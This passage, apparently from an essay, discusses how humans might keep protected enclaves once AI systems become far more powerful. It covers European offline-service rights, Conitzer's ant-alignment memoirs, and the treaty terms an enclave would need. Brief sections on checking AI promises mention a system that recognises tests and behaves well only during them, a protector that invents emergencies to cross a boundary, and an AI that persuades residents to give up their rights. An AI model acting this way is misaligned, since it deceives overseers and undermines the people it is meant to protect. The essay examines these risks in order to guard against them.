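In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Austria's Social Democratic party (SPÖ, 2026) welcomed the act's proposed right to a human contact person. The act is not yet law, and according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

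Digital-only public services have met more resistance. The Swiss cantons of Geneva and Neuchâtel added a "right to an offline life" to their constitutions in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 90 percent of the vote. The right guarantees that state services will never be entirely digital, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Zurich's authorities warned that running parallel systems would be costly. In November 2025, 74.61 percent of those voting in the canton rejected a broader initiative that included such a right, and 55.63 percent rejected a milder alternative, according to Swissinfo's *Voters prevent Zurich from imposing 30km/h limit on main roads*.

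In Austria, a Green member told Parliament in July 2026 that a 2024 amendment preserved a non-digital way to deal with public offices and courts, but members of the right-wing Freedom Party disputed this. Another speaker in Parliament wanted a single central office for people who avoid digital services, and opposed keeping every paper procedure. In Germany, the campaign group Digitalcourage (2026) wants a constitutional clause against compulsory digital services, which would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The legal scholar Kużelewska (2026) examines whether people should have a right to avoid the internet without being shut out of society.

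These measures may last because they serve many people. About 40 percent of Europeans lack basic digital skills, and everyone needs an alternative to digital services when the power fails, as it did across Spain and Portugal in April 2025. But the measures guarantee only that a person will be at the counter. That person can still ask an AI what to do, and communities get no say over the systems that govern them.

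### What would favour an enclave

Humans can choose what an AI system learns from, which behaviour its developers reward and which tests it must pass before release, whereas the Lakota had no control over what American children learned about treaties. This is probably the greatest advantage a human enclave would have, but humans would have to use it before the gap in power opens. A few companies and governments hold most of this control, and the people most likely to want an enclave may have little influence over them. The AIs could also later build successors with different values.

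AI systems might also make promises that others could check. The Mennonites had no way to check whether a tsar's grandson would keep the tsar's promises. Inspectors could in principle examine an AI's software and run copies of it through situations in which it would benefit from breaking its promise. They would also need to confirm that the system in charge was the one they had tested, and repeat the work for every later version. A system that recognised a test might behave well only during the test. Human inspectors would struggle to understand a superintelligence, and if AI systems did the inspecting, people would need grounds to trust those systems too.

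Promises about actions would be easier to check than promises about motives. Residents could see for themselves whether machines had crossed the boundary, but they would find it much harder to verify a promise to keep caring about them.

A third advantage is that AIs able to work in space could get energy and metals elsewhere. Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that, after a few decades of access to space, the planet might be a small part of what the AIs owned. But Earth would probably tempt AIs most before they could leave it, so an agreement would be hardest to keep in its early years.

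### Humans who obey ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that building a protector that wanted to do as humans wished might still go badly if it understood far more than they did. He writes short memoirs in the voices of imagined humans who serve ants. These humans do what the ants would want in the ants' own terms, which is how people usually think about aligning AI with themselves.

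In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, because no ant could have wanted them to, so when a disease strikes, they carry on with their tasks while colonies collapse. When the humans have more freedom, they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies, because killing anteaters satisfies them and they want more to kill.

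Conitzer then considers restricting what the humans may do. Some may study freely but only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. Others may act, but only in ways an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die out.

The sixth memoir comes closest to a protected enclave. In it, the humans may do anything except change the ants' way of life. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and learn to deflect meteorites, all to keep the ants safe. The ant hill is sacred, so nobody may alter it or move it to another planet. The ants survive without knowing that other planets exist. They might have liked to live on one, even in a slightly different kind of hill, but the arrangement gives them no way to choose that.

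In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. Its members disagree, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant with that understanding would no longer be much like an ant.

The analogy is probably too pessimistic about disease. Humans, unlike ants, already have the idea of a cure, so they could ask a protector to keep them healthy by any means they would accept after hearing an explanation. Conitzer also considers that AI might stay close enough to human understanding for people to judge its proposals with effort and help, though he sees little reason for confidence. His argument is stronger where a protector has options that no explanation could convey, because the protector could then follow every request the residents made and still leave them without something they would have valued greatly.

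### What a proposal would have to specify

A serious plan for an enclave would need at least six terms, each with difficulties that a general promise of protection would hide.

The boundary would have to cover the land, the air above it, the rivers that flow into it and the sunlight that reaches it. The enclave would also need rules about which signals may enter and whether residents may sell land. Someone other than the protector should settle factual disputes, because otherwise the protector can redraw the map, as Ecuador's government did.

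Air and heat limits would have to be numerical and apply to the whole planet. For instance, a cap on waste heat at 0.1 percent of absorbed sunlight would allow six times current human energy use. With 30 percent annual growth, the AIs would reach it in about seven years. Reviews every two years, like those the Inter-American Court ordered for Ecuador's protected zone, would be too infrequent, because energy use would rise by 69 percent between them. Residents would also need their own instruments to measure the air and temperature.

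A proposal should specify who would guard the boundary and what the guards could do inside it. They might need to enter during an epidemic, but if they alone decide what counts as an emergency, they could declare one whenever they wanted to enter. They could also monitor the border without monitoring the people inside.

The guarantor may be the hardest role to fill. It would need the power to punish the protector, and a reason to do so even when that would harm its own interests. Another AI might have such a reason if it feared losing its own property next. If there is no such guarantor, people proposing the enclave should acknowledge that it depends on the protector's goodwill.

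The right to leave would have to include financial support, since people who left could not count on finding work. Children would need enough schooling to understand the choice, and someone outside their family they could report abuse to. The plan should also cover whether people who leave may return, and whether AI systems may try to recruit residents.

**Amendment** rules have to let residents change the agreement without letting the protector talk them into giving it up. A permanent text would bind later generations to terms they couldn't change. One possible rule would let only residents propose changes, and would require two votes 25 years apart to give up land or rights. A persuasive AI would then have to convince many people who were children, or not yet born, at the first vote. Emergencies could not wait that long, so residents might also approve temporary measures that expired after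 a year unless they voted to renew them.
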